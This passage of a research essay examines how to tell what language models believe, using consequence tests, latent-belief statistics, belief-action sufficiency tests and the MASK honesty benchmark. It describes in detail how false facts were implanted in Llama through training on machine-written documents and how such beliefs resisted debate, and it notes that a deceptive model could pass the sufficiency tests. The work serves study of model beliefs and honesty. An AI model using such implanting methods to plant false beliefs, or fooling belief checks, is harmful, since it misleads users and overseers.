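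- Logical implication: a yes-or-no question about something that must be true if the answer is correct.
- Thematic association: a multiple-choice question that asks the model to pick out the correct answer from similar alternatives, using a different attribute from the original question.

Each question had to name its subject, and a second check removed any that only rephrased the original. Another model then had to answer the question correctly without seeing the original, a further model checked it against web searches, and at least two of three human experts had to approve it. About eight neighbouring questions per fact remained.

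The resulting score multiplies how often a model answers the original question correctly, $\hat{p}_0$, by the geometric mean of how often it answers the $m$ neighbouring questions correctly:

$$S = \hat{p}_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

If a model always answers the original correctly, and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time, the score is $(0.09)^{1/4}$, or 0.55. An ordinary average would be 0.75. The score is a geometric mean, so a single weak neighbour lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average, and one neighbour that the model never gets right makes it 0.

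Xu and colleagues then took facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 tries and asked about them again after showing the model misleading material. In one setting, other AI "participants" gave wrong answers or discussed a similar but incorrect candidate. Across four models, accuracy fell by 11–19% for the top-scoring 35% of facts and by 23–29% for the bottom 35%. The score therefore detects a weakness that repeating the question doesn't. But the difference nearly disappeared when OLMo 2 reasoned before answering questions about misleading documents, with accuracy falling by 21.9% in the top group and 22.6% in the bottom one.

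It is less clear what the score measures. The top-scoring facts were also easier and better known, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10 versus about 4 for the bottom group. Models' beliefs about familiar facts may simply be more stable, in which case the neighbours would indicate familiarity without helping to stabilise the belief.

Many of the neighbours aren't consequences of the original fact, either. One question asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railway began, and a model answered "Belfast" every time. One neighbouring question was whether Belfast is on the coast, which doesn't follow from anything about the railway. Another was whether Belfast is in Waldo County, and the model answered no. It later read a misleading passage that placed Burnham Junction in that county, and changed its answer about the railway to Burnham Junction. This was fairly sensible,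 given its mistake about the county. The faulty belief was about geography, and a low score for the railway fact wouldn't reveal that.

### Twenty-four false facts

To find out what a model does with a belief, it helps to know where the belief came from. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, using three methods:

- Prompting: Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of hidden instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
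- Direct editing: an algorithm called AlphaEdit altered the model's stored associations, for example so that the temperature for baking cakes led to 450°F instead of 350°F.
- Document training: the model trained on 40,000 machine-written articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treated the false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then ran three consequence tests. Downstream tasks were practical jobs, such as writing code for a smart oven. Causal implications were questions about an effect of the fact, worded without mentioning the fact, such as what heat-safety rules commercial bakeries need. Fermi estimates were rough calculations of a quantity the fact should influence, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one.

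After prompting or document training, the model generally used the false fact in all three tests. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one aspect or consequence of a fact without changing the rest.

The other two methods, prompting and document training, differed in how well the belief survived challenges. When the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, prompted beliefs weakened substantially, while beliefs from document training weakened only slightly. In a four-turn debate with Claude, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while document-trained models usually defended it. Even with longer reasoning, a document-trained Qwen model changed sides partway through in no more than about 10% of cases.

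For document training, the results also depended on how plausible the false fact was:

| Type of false fact | Example | Used in downstream tasks? | Asked to find errors in a text that states it | Probe trained to catch implanted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends (5 facts) | Syria's government crushed the December 2024 uprising | Usually | Usually misses the error | Missed all 5 |
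| Earlier events (5) | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Usually | Usually misses the error | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical errors (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually misses the error | Caught them |
| Egregious errors (9) | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less often | Often finds the error | Caught them |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unedited model often favoured the false version of these events too. The probe results come from a smaller Llama model that had learned 20 false and 20 true facts at once. A simpler probe, trained only on general knowledge, classified most of the false facts as true after either prompting or document training. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe can tell implanted facts apart for reasons other than disbelief. For example, the probe may have responded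 to the unusually many words expressing surprise in the training documents.

The researchers also ran the experiment with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of the false fact in place of the varied documents. The resulting model did about as well as the first on direct questions, but considerably worse on consequence tests. A study that relied on reworded questions would have missed this difference.

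A model can pass a consequence test without inferring anything. The researchers based the training documents on a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true, including some of its implications, so the model might recall an implication it read. It might also mention the fact without relying on it. One false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for the tuition revenue of courses combining psychology and finance, the model cited this discovery as a reason for the courses' growth, but calculated the revenue by multiplying the number of courses by enrolment and fees. Training on the documents makes models mention the new fact more often, even in loosely related conversations, and the researchers reduced this tendency but didn't eliminate it.

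When a reply mentions neither version of the fact, the judging rules count it as believing the truth for causal implications, but as ambiguous for Fermi estimates, where it is excluded. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 40 rely on the false fact, 10 rely on the true one and 50 mention neither. The false belief scores 40% under the causal implications rule and 80% under the Fermi rule. Counting a reply that mentions neither as believing the truth makes some sense if the question is about the fact itself, since a model that believed the false version would have to mention it, but less if the question is about safety rules and the fact is only one of many things that bear on them.

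The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your* raises a more basic objection, arguing that existing measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. Slocum and colleagues partly address this by showing that when a false answer would cause real harm, a model told to pretend gave it much less often than a document-trained model did, at least for subtle errors and events before the training data ends. But the post notes that models will sometimes role-play beliefs they consider harmful, so this comparison doesn't settle whether a model holds a belief or is role-playing it.

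### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth. After document training, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when asked to critique a text that stated this law, it could identify the law as false.

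The four matching criteria give different accounts of what this model believes:

| Criterion | How it treats the two tasks | What the model believes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A request to critique a text isn't a paraphrase of a physics question, so the critique doesn't count | The inverse-cube law |
| Mutual entailment | Stating the law in an answer and calling it false in a critique affirm and deny the same claim | It contradicts itself |
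| Consequences | Each response is evidence, and the two point in opposite directions | Uncertain, depending on how much weight each response gets |
| Shared latent belief | One number has to predict both responses | A belief of middling strength, which predicts neither response well |

Mutual entailment holds only if the model's answer includes the law. An answer of just "one-eighth" gives the result of one change in distance, which doesn't entail a law that applies at every distance.

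The critique prompt also contains a hint. The version that Slocum and colleagues print says that another language model with some false beliefs wrote the text, and asks what exactly is false. Someone unsure about gravity might reasonably take this as a reason to doubt the law. But the hint can't be the whole explanation, because the model that had learned the false result of the Kansas vote received the same hint and still said that the amendment had passed. With gravity, the model had far more correct information to draw on, since its original training text must have stated Newton's law many times.

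This looks like the fragmented belief that Lewis described, in which case making the model consider both tasks together should reduce the conflict. In a similar test, the researchers showed models an answer based on the false fact, asked for a critique, and then asked the original question again. For egregious errors, far fewer of the new answers followed the false fact. But the prompt gave the same kind of hint, so this result only moderately supports fragmentation. It still seems more accurate to say that the model has both laws available and uses them for different tasks than to call one of them its real belief.

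This may not be unique to implanted beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that how much a belief varies with context probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it.

### When a failed test isn't about the belief

The most serious objection to consequence tests is holist, meaning that it starts from the idea that beliefs have consequences only in combination. Let $B$ be the belief under test, $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ the background beliefs, and $C$ the consequence:

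$$B, A_1, \ldots, A_n \models C$$

A model that denies $C$ may lack $B$, or it may lack one of the background beliefs, or it may hold all these beliefs but fail to infer $C$. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued similarly in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, so a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

The claim that cakes bake at 450°F shows how many assumptions a test can involve. The implanted version also included frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, but the temperature alone is enough to make the point:

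| Test | Extra premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Write code for a smart oven with a cake setting | The default should follow standard practice; the user wants an ordinary cake; the oven has no fan, which would call for a lower temperature |
| Describe heat-safety rules for commercial bakeries | Bakeries make many cakes; hotter ovens need stricter rules; nothing else the bakery makes already requires 450°F |
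| Estimate what bakeries spend on oven maintenance | Cakes take up much of the ovens' time; the extra heat wears out parts faster; bakeries haven't bought sturdier ovens to compensate; the effect is large enough to show in a rough estimate |

At least one of these premises is false. Bakers often bake bread at around 450°F, so a bakery that makes both bread and cakes would need much the same safety rules whatever temperature it used for cakes. A model that believed the false claim and also knew about bread should give the ordinary answer, so a judge would be wrong to count that answer as disbelief.

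The maintenance estimate has a different problem. If the extra heat raised an annual cost of $10,000 by 15%, the answer would be $11,500. Rough estimates can easily vary by more than $1,500 from one run to the next, so the figure is weak evidence about the belief. The judge has to look for a mention of the temperature instead.

The link between a belief and its consequences can be even looser. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, one implanted claim is that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and a listed consequence is that school science curricula changed in 2025. Someone could be certain about the planet and still doubt that schools would change their curricula so quickly. The study filtered out restatements, which keeps questions about the claim separate from questions about its consequences, but answers about the remaining consequences can be quite weak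 evidence of the belief.

Training can also damage the background beliefs. The same study scored ordinary statements before and after training, on a scale where true ones should score near 1 and false ones near 0. In its larger model, true statements averaged 0.90 before training, 0.83 after training on the cake claim, and 0.70 after training on the claim that mathematics varies from place to place. A model might therefore learn the new claim and still fail a consequence test because it has become less sure of something else.

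Slocum and colleagues try to limit the problem by supplying background in their documents. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for example, it would be unclear whether a year would still be the same length, and a detailed description can specify this. But the more background the documents contain, the more likely it is that the model recalled a correct answer from them.

Consequence tests are still useful. In the earlier calculation, one failure multiplied the odds of belief by 0.43. Three independent failures would multiply them by about 0.08, which is strong evidence that the model lacks the belief. But failures are independent only if the tests rely on different premises. A model could fail ten questions about oven wear because it believes that heat doesn't damage ovens.

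### Control questions for the cake claim

Suppose a model says that cakes bake at 450°F, but its maintenance estimate takes no account of this. A researcher could separate the explanations with a few more questions:

1. Ask about each premise separately, such as "Do ovens wear out faster when they run hotter?" A wrong answer points to a missing background belief.
2. State every premise in the prompt, including the 450°F claim, and ask how maintenance costs would compare with those at 350°F. If the model still gets it wrong, it has trouble with the inference.
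3. State every premise except the cake temperature. If the model succeeds in the second test but fails here, the problem lies with the cake belief, which it either lacks or doesn't bring to mind.
4. Ask for the cake temperature first, then for the maintenance estimate in the same conversation. If the estimate now reflects 450°F, the model probably had the belief and hadn't used it. It could also be taking its own previous answer as an instruction, so this result is less conclusive.

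The researcher should also put the same questions to the unedited model, to see how often it passes without the belief. The researcher could also test a copy trained to believe that cakes bake at 250°F, whose estimates should move in the opposite direction. Questions that the claim shouldn't affect, such as what temperature bread bakes at, would show whether training had changed the model's beliefs about ovens in general.

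*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses several of these controls. The researchers trained models to hold positive or negative beliefs about themselves, and decided in advance which tasks each pair of opposite beliefs should affect. They predicted, for example, that a model trained to believe it was worthless would state its own needs less often than one trained to believe it was worthy. In the Gemma model, the difference was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 and 1.7 for two other pairs of negative and positive beliefs. Accuracy on factual questions, which served as a control, changed by at most 2.5 points in two of the models and by up to 5.5 in a third. Other measures, including confidence and giving up on hard problems, shifted with any negative belief, so without the other pairs a researcher could easily have mistaken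 those shifts for consequences of believing oneself worthless.

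## Can one hidden degree of belief explain answers to many prompts?

Any single consequence test can fail for reasons unrelated to the belief being tested. One way around this is to look for something that explains all the model's answers together. Under the latent belief criterion, prompts count as asking about the same proposition if one hidden number, representing how strongly the model believes something, predicts its answers to all of them. The prompts needn't be paraphrases, and their answers needn't entail one another. For example, a model could use the same degree of belief to state a probability, make a decision about a medical test and respond to the offer of a bet.

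### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

The criterion comes from interpretationism, the view that behaviour settles what a system believes. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out a stranger's beliefs and the meanings of the stranger's words at the same time, starting from which sentences the stranger accepts in which circumstances. The interpreter can only start by assuming that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent. David Lewis posed a similar problem but gave the interpreter every physical fact about the person. Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. On his view, for a chess computer to believe that its queen is in danger is just for us to be able to predict its moves by supposing that it has this belief and wants to win.

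Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models, and they regard the resulting beliefs as real rather than as a convenient fiction. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist because they are part of the best theory of the geological evidence. On his view, beliefs likewise exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system has a matching structure.

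In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, holding that to believe something is to have a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, which language models may lack, so Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*" for a system that has the rest of the pattern. Besides answering direct questions consistently, a model with a belief* would use the claim when it is relevant to another topic, rarely deny it or profess ignorance of it, and keep to it unless given new evidence.

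By this standard, models from early 2025 had a belief* that Paris is the capital of France but lacked beliefs* about much of the periodic table. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. This resembles the in-between believing that Schwitzgebel had described in people in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*.

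Schwitzgebel also compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means tending to act and feel in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism is responsible. Psychologists measure extraversion by asking many questions and estimating one number that accounts for the answers, and researchers can try the same with a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that even research on models' internals should start from behaviour, because attempts to match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile on their own.

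But a model that always says "yes" is perfectly predictable, so predictability isn't enough. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, says that the prediction has to go through a process we can recognise as acting on a belief, and takes the standard for this from decision theory. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles are coherent enough acts as if maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities can serve as the person's degrees of belief.

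### From one number to sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a statistical model. Suppose a language model reads a patient's record, which gives details such as age, weight and history of high blood pressure, but not whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. Let $z$, a number between 0 and 1, be the language model's degree of belief that this patient has the disease. The statistical model works as follows:

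1. Each patient has their own $z$. The researchers estimate from the data how common high and low values are.
2. If prompt $j$ asks for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, the chance of a "yes" rises with $z$:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = a_j + b_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad b_j > 0$$

3. If the prompt asks for a probability, the reported number varies randomly around $z$, following a Beta distribution with mean $z$.
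4. Once $z$ is fixed, the answers are independent of one another, so any correlation between them across patients has to come from $z$.

The logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The constants $a_j$ and $b_j$ describe how the language model responds to prompt $j$ and are the same for every patient. Together they determine the threshold, the value of $z$ at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The slope $b_j$ determines how sharply the probability of "yes" changes near the threshold. With a threshold of one-third and a slope of 4, a belief of 0.4 gives "yes" 76% of the time and a belief of 0.3 gives it 35% of the time. With a slope of 1, the figures are 57% and 46%, so we can infer little about the belief from the decision.

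Inference works backwards from the answers to $z$. If a patient's $z$ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.3 and the slope is 4, a single "yes" raises the probability of 0.4 from 50% to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.35), or 68%. More answers narrow the estimate further, and the researcher can then use it to predict answers to prompts that were held back. Exam designers use nearly the same equation to estimate a pupil's ability from questions of varying difficulty.

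The requirement that $b_j$ be positive is important because it means a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If we could decode $z$ however we liked, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, its first sixteen digits could list the sixteen answers, which the requirement rules out.

The Beta distribution has some independent support. Its variance is $z(1-z)/(\phi+1)$, where $\phi$ measures how precise the reports are, so reports should scatter most when the belief $z$ is near 0.5 and least when it is near 0 or 1. With $\phi = 20$, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points at $z = 0.5$ and 6.5 at $z = 0.1$. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they asked models to judge the same event repeatedly.

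### One decision in three framings

Most of the decision prompts come in sets of three that should lead to the same choice. In one set, the kidney prompts tell the model to do the following:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

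If $p$ is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected value of $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ is above one-third. The expected loss is $1-p$ from screening and $2p$ from not screening, and these are also equal when $p$ is one-third.

| Framing | Belief of 0.4 | Belief of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 33.3% | Above it: screen | Below it: don't screen |
| Missed case costs 2, false alarm costs 1 | Expected cost 0.6 if screened, 0.8 if not: screen | Expected cost 0.7 if screened, 0.6 if not: don't screen |
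| Win 2 or lose 1 | Expected value +0.2: accept | Expected value −0.1: decline |

More generally, if a win earns $r$ points for every point at risk, the bet is worth taking when $p$ is above $1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for $r$, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Neither the rewording criterion nor mutual entailment would count these prompts as asking about the same proposition. Accepting a bet on kidney disease doesn't mean the same as recommending a screening test, and someone could do one without the other. The prompts are equivalent only for an agent that cares about nothing but the stated payoffs. People often respond differently to equivalent framings, so a researcher can't assume that answers to the three prompts will agree.

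### What the sixteen prompts revealed

The sixteen prompts are the twelve decisions in these sets, a plain decision with no stated payoffs, a question asking for a numerical probability, and two multiple-choice questions about how likely the event is. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models these prompts for 500 cases in each of three domains. The kidney cases came from an American health survey. In the second domain, the model judged one player after reading the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

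The researchers estimated the constants on some cases and tested predictions on others. They inferred $z$ from the three questions about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For capable models, the chance that the predictions put two cases in the right order (the concordance, which is the same as AUROC for yes-or-no answers) was roughly 0.8 to 0.95. The predictions also accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The less capable models were much less predictable.

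Those results leave each prompt free to have its own threshold. In a stricter test, all the prompts with stated payoffs shared one equation, which used the threshold $\tau_j$ that the instructions imply:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = a + b\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

The researchers fitted this equation to two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and used it to predict the remaining one. For the best models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions still explained around 60–80% of the variation. Someone who had seen only such a model's decisions about werewolves and experiments could therefore predict its bets on kidney disease rather well. This is the strongest result in the study, because it would be unexpected from a model that had learned a separate habit for each kind of prompt.

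A single answer often predicted nearly as well as the full set. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, because chance is 0.50. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

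Framing effects were also smaller in more capable models. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, the estimated thresholds differed between framings that should have been equivalent, and weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was worded differently. These differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the nine models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't reliably convert them into the probabilities given in the instructions.

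Other researchers are more pessimistic about coherence. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistencies in the probabilities models give. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes work in which models widely violated the axioms of expected utility, though less when they reasoned for longer. It also cites a study that exploited models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a patient has kidney disease and a 50% chance that the patient doesn't. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the disease is present and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it's absent.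 If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and receives $1 whether or not the patient has the disease.

This contradicts the latent belief results less than it seems to. A model could overstate every probability by ten points and still rank all its patients correctly and act on the ranking. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also break the axioms of probability, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. Both kinds of research also show a similar trend with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes's rule.

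### Runs that reach different beliefs

A language model that reasons before answering can reason differently each time, so two runs on the same case may end up with different beliefs. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every domain. They then sampled five probabilities from each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences among answers that followed the same reasoning.

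They also found that a model's stated probabilities predicted its decisions, and the reverse, even when the two came from different reasoning about the same case. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both came from the same reasoning.

This helps address the worry that, in the main results, a patient's age might drive each answer separately, in which case $z$ would describe the patient and tell us little about the model. The patient is the same in all five pieces of reasoning, so if answers agree more closely when they share a piece of reasoning, $z$ must partly reflect the point the model's reasoning had reached in that run.

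It also complicates the idea that repeating a prompt measures noise. Suppose a model screens a patient in one run and in another gives a 20% chance of disease, which is too low to justify screening. Each run may have been consistent with its own belief. A better test for inconsistency would be to let the model reason once, then give each prompt to a separate copy of that conversation. This fits fairly well with Goldstein and Lederman's view that each conversation is an agent with its own beliefs. The predictions that worked across different reasoning suggest that those agents have a good deal in common.

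Repeating a question within one conversation creates a different problem. *From Drift to Coherence* reports an experiment in which models repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question, and their beliefs drifted early in the sequence. A coherent believer shouldn't expect its view to drift, because if it expected to be more confident after answering, it should be more confident already.

### Does the stated probability leave anything out?

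If a stated probability really is the belief behind a decision, it should contain everything the model knows that bears on the decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this into a test. Once we know the stated belief, the model's action should carry no further information about the outcome:

$$\text{action} \perp \text{outcome} \mid \text{stated belief}$$

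Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses 40 of them as having the disease and 60 as not having it. Suppose also that 30 of the 100 really have it. If 12 of the sick patients are among the 40 and 18 are among the 60, the disease rate is 30% in both groups, and the diagnoses add no information to the stated probability. If 20 are among the 40 and 10 are among the 60, the rates are 50% and 17%. The diagnoses then separate sick patients from healthy ones better than the stated probabilities do, so the model was using information that it didn't report.

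A model can pass the test even if its stated belief is inaccurate. If half the patients in each group had the disease, the model would be badly overoptimistic but would still pass. The test also needs no assumption about how much weight the model gives to missing a case. It is therefore a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, which requires a model to act on its supposed beliefs.

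Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning on four diagnostic tasks. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the strict test. To gauge the size of the failures, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then measured how much adding the model's action reduced the squared error. The average reduction was about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. Among the tasks, the reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and only 2% for fever.

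The failures may partly come from the design. The researchers asked for beliefs and actions in separate conversations so that stating a number wouldn't influence the decision, but separate runs can reach different beliefs. If one run picks up a worrying sign in the record and diagnoses the disease, while another misses it and reports 30%, the action carries extra information even though neither run misstated its belief. Rounding could have the same effect if a model reports "30%" whenever its belief is between 27% and 33%. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the test that replaced the single stated probability with the latent belief. For highly capable models, the information left over in the decisions averaged below 5%, relative to how common the outcome was. They used other models and mostly other tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

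A model without beliefs could also pass by reporting random numbers and acting at random. Yamin and colleagues therefore checked whether, as the stated probability of a condition rises, choices move consistently towards the actions that would be more valuable if the patient had it. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. Another six were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed level, and Llama's choices about fever moved in the opposite direction.

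The researchers prove that these two conditions are all anyone can test from stated beliefs and actions without assuming what the agent wants. If both hold, some nearly rational agent with the stated belief would behave exactly the same way. They add that a sophisticated enough deceiver could also meet both conditions.

Good results on these tests didn't guarantee coherent probabilities. A patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks with and without another symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. If the symptom has a 25% chance, and the risk is 60% with it and 20% without it, the overall risk should be $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.2$, or 30%. The models' estimates, including those from models that did well on the other tests, broke this rule considerably more than a simple statistical predictor's did.

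### A theory chose the prompts

Smolin and Wilder wrote all sixteen prompts to depend on one event per case and used decision theory to set the payoffs. They also had to decide which option counted as "yes", since a question about whether the patient is free of disease would need its answers reversed before $b_j$ could be positive. So they had matched the prompts before fitting anything. Their experiment tests whether a model behaves coherently across prompts that an ideal agent would treat alike, rather than discovering which prompts go together.

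Wilder accepts that the method needs a standard of this kind. We could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires to the model. For example, a model that declines every good bet might want to lose points. Unless we assume something about how beliefs and actions should fit together, we can't predict anything from the claim that a model has a belief.

I think this is right, and it is a good answer for someone asking whether models have beliefs at all. It is less helpful for someone who wants the latent variable to replace judgements about meaning. The method works better as a check on those judgements. A researcher can propose that a new prompt belongs with the others and see whether the old answers predict the new ones. If they don't, that is evidence that the prompt doesn't belong or that the model is incoherent. Successful prediction is weaker evidence that the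 prompt belongs, because the old answers may also predict answers to prompts about something else.

### Caution that looks like doubt

Suppose a model believes that a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease. It recommends screening at a threshold of 33.3% but declines the bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. Its degree of belief, $p$, might be lower when it bets. Or it might count each point lost as heavily as two points won, which makes the bet worth $2p - 2(1-p)$, so the model accepts only if $p$ is above 50%. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion could explain behaviour like this and take no position on whether framing effects are irrational.

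The main model can account for constant caution because each prompt has its own threshold. If the language model is equally cautious about all bets, the betting threshold rises and $z$ doesn't change. However, the same equation would fit equally well if betting lowered the language model's belief by a constant amount in logits. We can't distinguish these two explanations from the data, so preferring the first is a decision to keep the belief fixed and let the attitude to risk vary.

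The sufficiency test is better protected, because Yamin and colleagues prove that it still holds for an agent who weighs losses more than gains and distorts probabilities, as in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. As long as the agent's caution depends on the record only through its belief, we learn nothing more about the outcome from its actions once we know that belief. So risk aversion of this kind can't explain the failures they found.

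Preferences that vary from patient to patient are harder to deal with. A doctor might screen a 45-year-old but not an 85-year-old with the same probability of disease, because the younger patient has more years to gain. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the value of an action depends only on the action and the outcome. Without some such restriction, any behaviour would count as rational, because an agent could prefer whatever it did for each record. But the doctor's preference is reasonable, and an observer who relied on the plain screening decision could mistake it for a difference in belief.

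### Separating correlated propositions

The most serious difficulty for the criterion is that a model's degrees of belief in two different propositions can be closely correlated. In most countries, parliament sits in the capital. If a researcher asked a model about many pairs of countries and cities, one number per pair would predict its answers both to "Is this city the capital?" and to "Does parliament sit in this city?" Exceptions such as the Netherlands, Chile and Bolivia would barely affect the average. By the latent belief criterion, the two questions would seem to concern one proposition, but they don't, since the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague and the capital is Amsterdam. Moore's two questions about the rain would raise the same problem.

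The propositions don't even need to be equally probable. Let $P$ be the proposition that a patient has kidney disease, and $Q$ the proposition that the patient has kidney disease that a particular test would detect. Suppose the odds of $Q$ are always half the odds of $P$. A model that acts when $Q$ reaches 20% then behaves the same as one that acts when $P$ reaches 33.3%, so the fitted threshold doesn't show which proposition the model is using. This could conceivably explain why weaker models had higher thresholds for bets. A model might assume that the bet pays only if someone confirms the diagnosis, which is less likely than the patient having the disease.

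Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two hidden numbers, but the predictions were no better. This is good evidence that their sixteen prompts don't require a second belief or disposition. It doesn't show that a single number means a single proposition, because they didn't include prompts about a distinct but correlated proposition. Even if they had, one number would have fit both propositions if the two moved together in every case.

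What would separate them is evidence that bears on one proposition and leaves the other alone. Werewolf is well suited to this. Let $P$ be that Jamie is a werewolf and $Q$ that the other players will vote Jamie out. In ordinary games these go together, since suspicious behaviour raises both. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write several prompts about each proposition, including a probability, a threshold decision and a bet, and put them to the model for a few hundred games.
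2. Edit each game so that the player whose view the model sees is the Seer, who can secretly learn one player's role each night, and has learned that Jamie is innocent. Leave the public conversation unchanged.
3. Make a second version in which the Seer has learned that Jamie is a werewolf, but the other players' accusations are now against someone else.
4. Fit the statistical model with one hidden number and with two, and compare how well each predicts answers about the edited games.

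In the first edit, a model that understands the game should lower its belief in $P$ from, say, 60% to nearly zero. Its belief in $Q$ should fall much less, because the other players don't know what the Seer knows. In the second edit, its belief in $P$ should rise while its belief in $Q$ falls. A single number inferred from the answers about $P$ would therefore predict the answers about $Q$ badly, even if it had predicted them almost perfectly in the original games. The same edits would also test the prompts that are supposed to match, because the bet, the threshold and the stated probability for $P$ should move together in both edits.

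Some pairs would survive every edit. Each player in Werewolf is on either the villagers' team or the werewolves', so "Jamie is a werewolf" and "Jamie is not on the villagers' team" are true in exactly the same games. No evidence consistent with the rules could raise the probability of only one of them. The experiment would count them as the same proposition, as Stalnaker and Lewis would. If a model's answers about them still differed, the researcher would have to check whether it had failed to apply a rule of the game before concluding that it held two beliefs.

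## How do honesty scores change with the criterion?

MASK, the honesty benchmark that Ren and colleagues released in March 2025, uses a fixed procedure to decide what a model believes and whether a statement it makes under pressure contradicts that belief. AI companies now quote MASK scores when they release models, so the benchmark's rules for matching prompts affect which models look honest.

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. A model that wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so under pressure, is therefore honest but inaccurate. The researchers chose scenarios, such as press statements and grant proposals, where a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, and they don't check for intention in each case.

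### From a pressure prompt to a verdict

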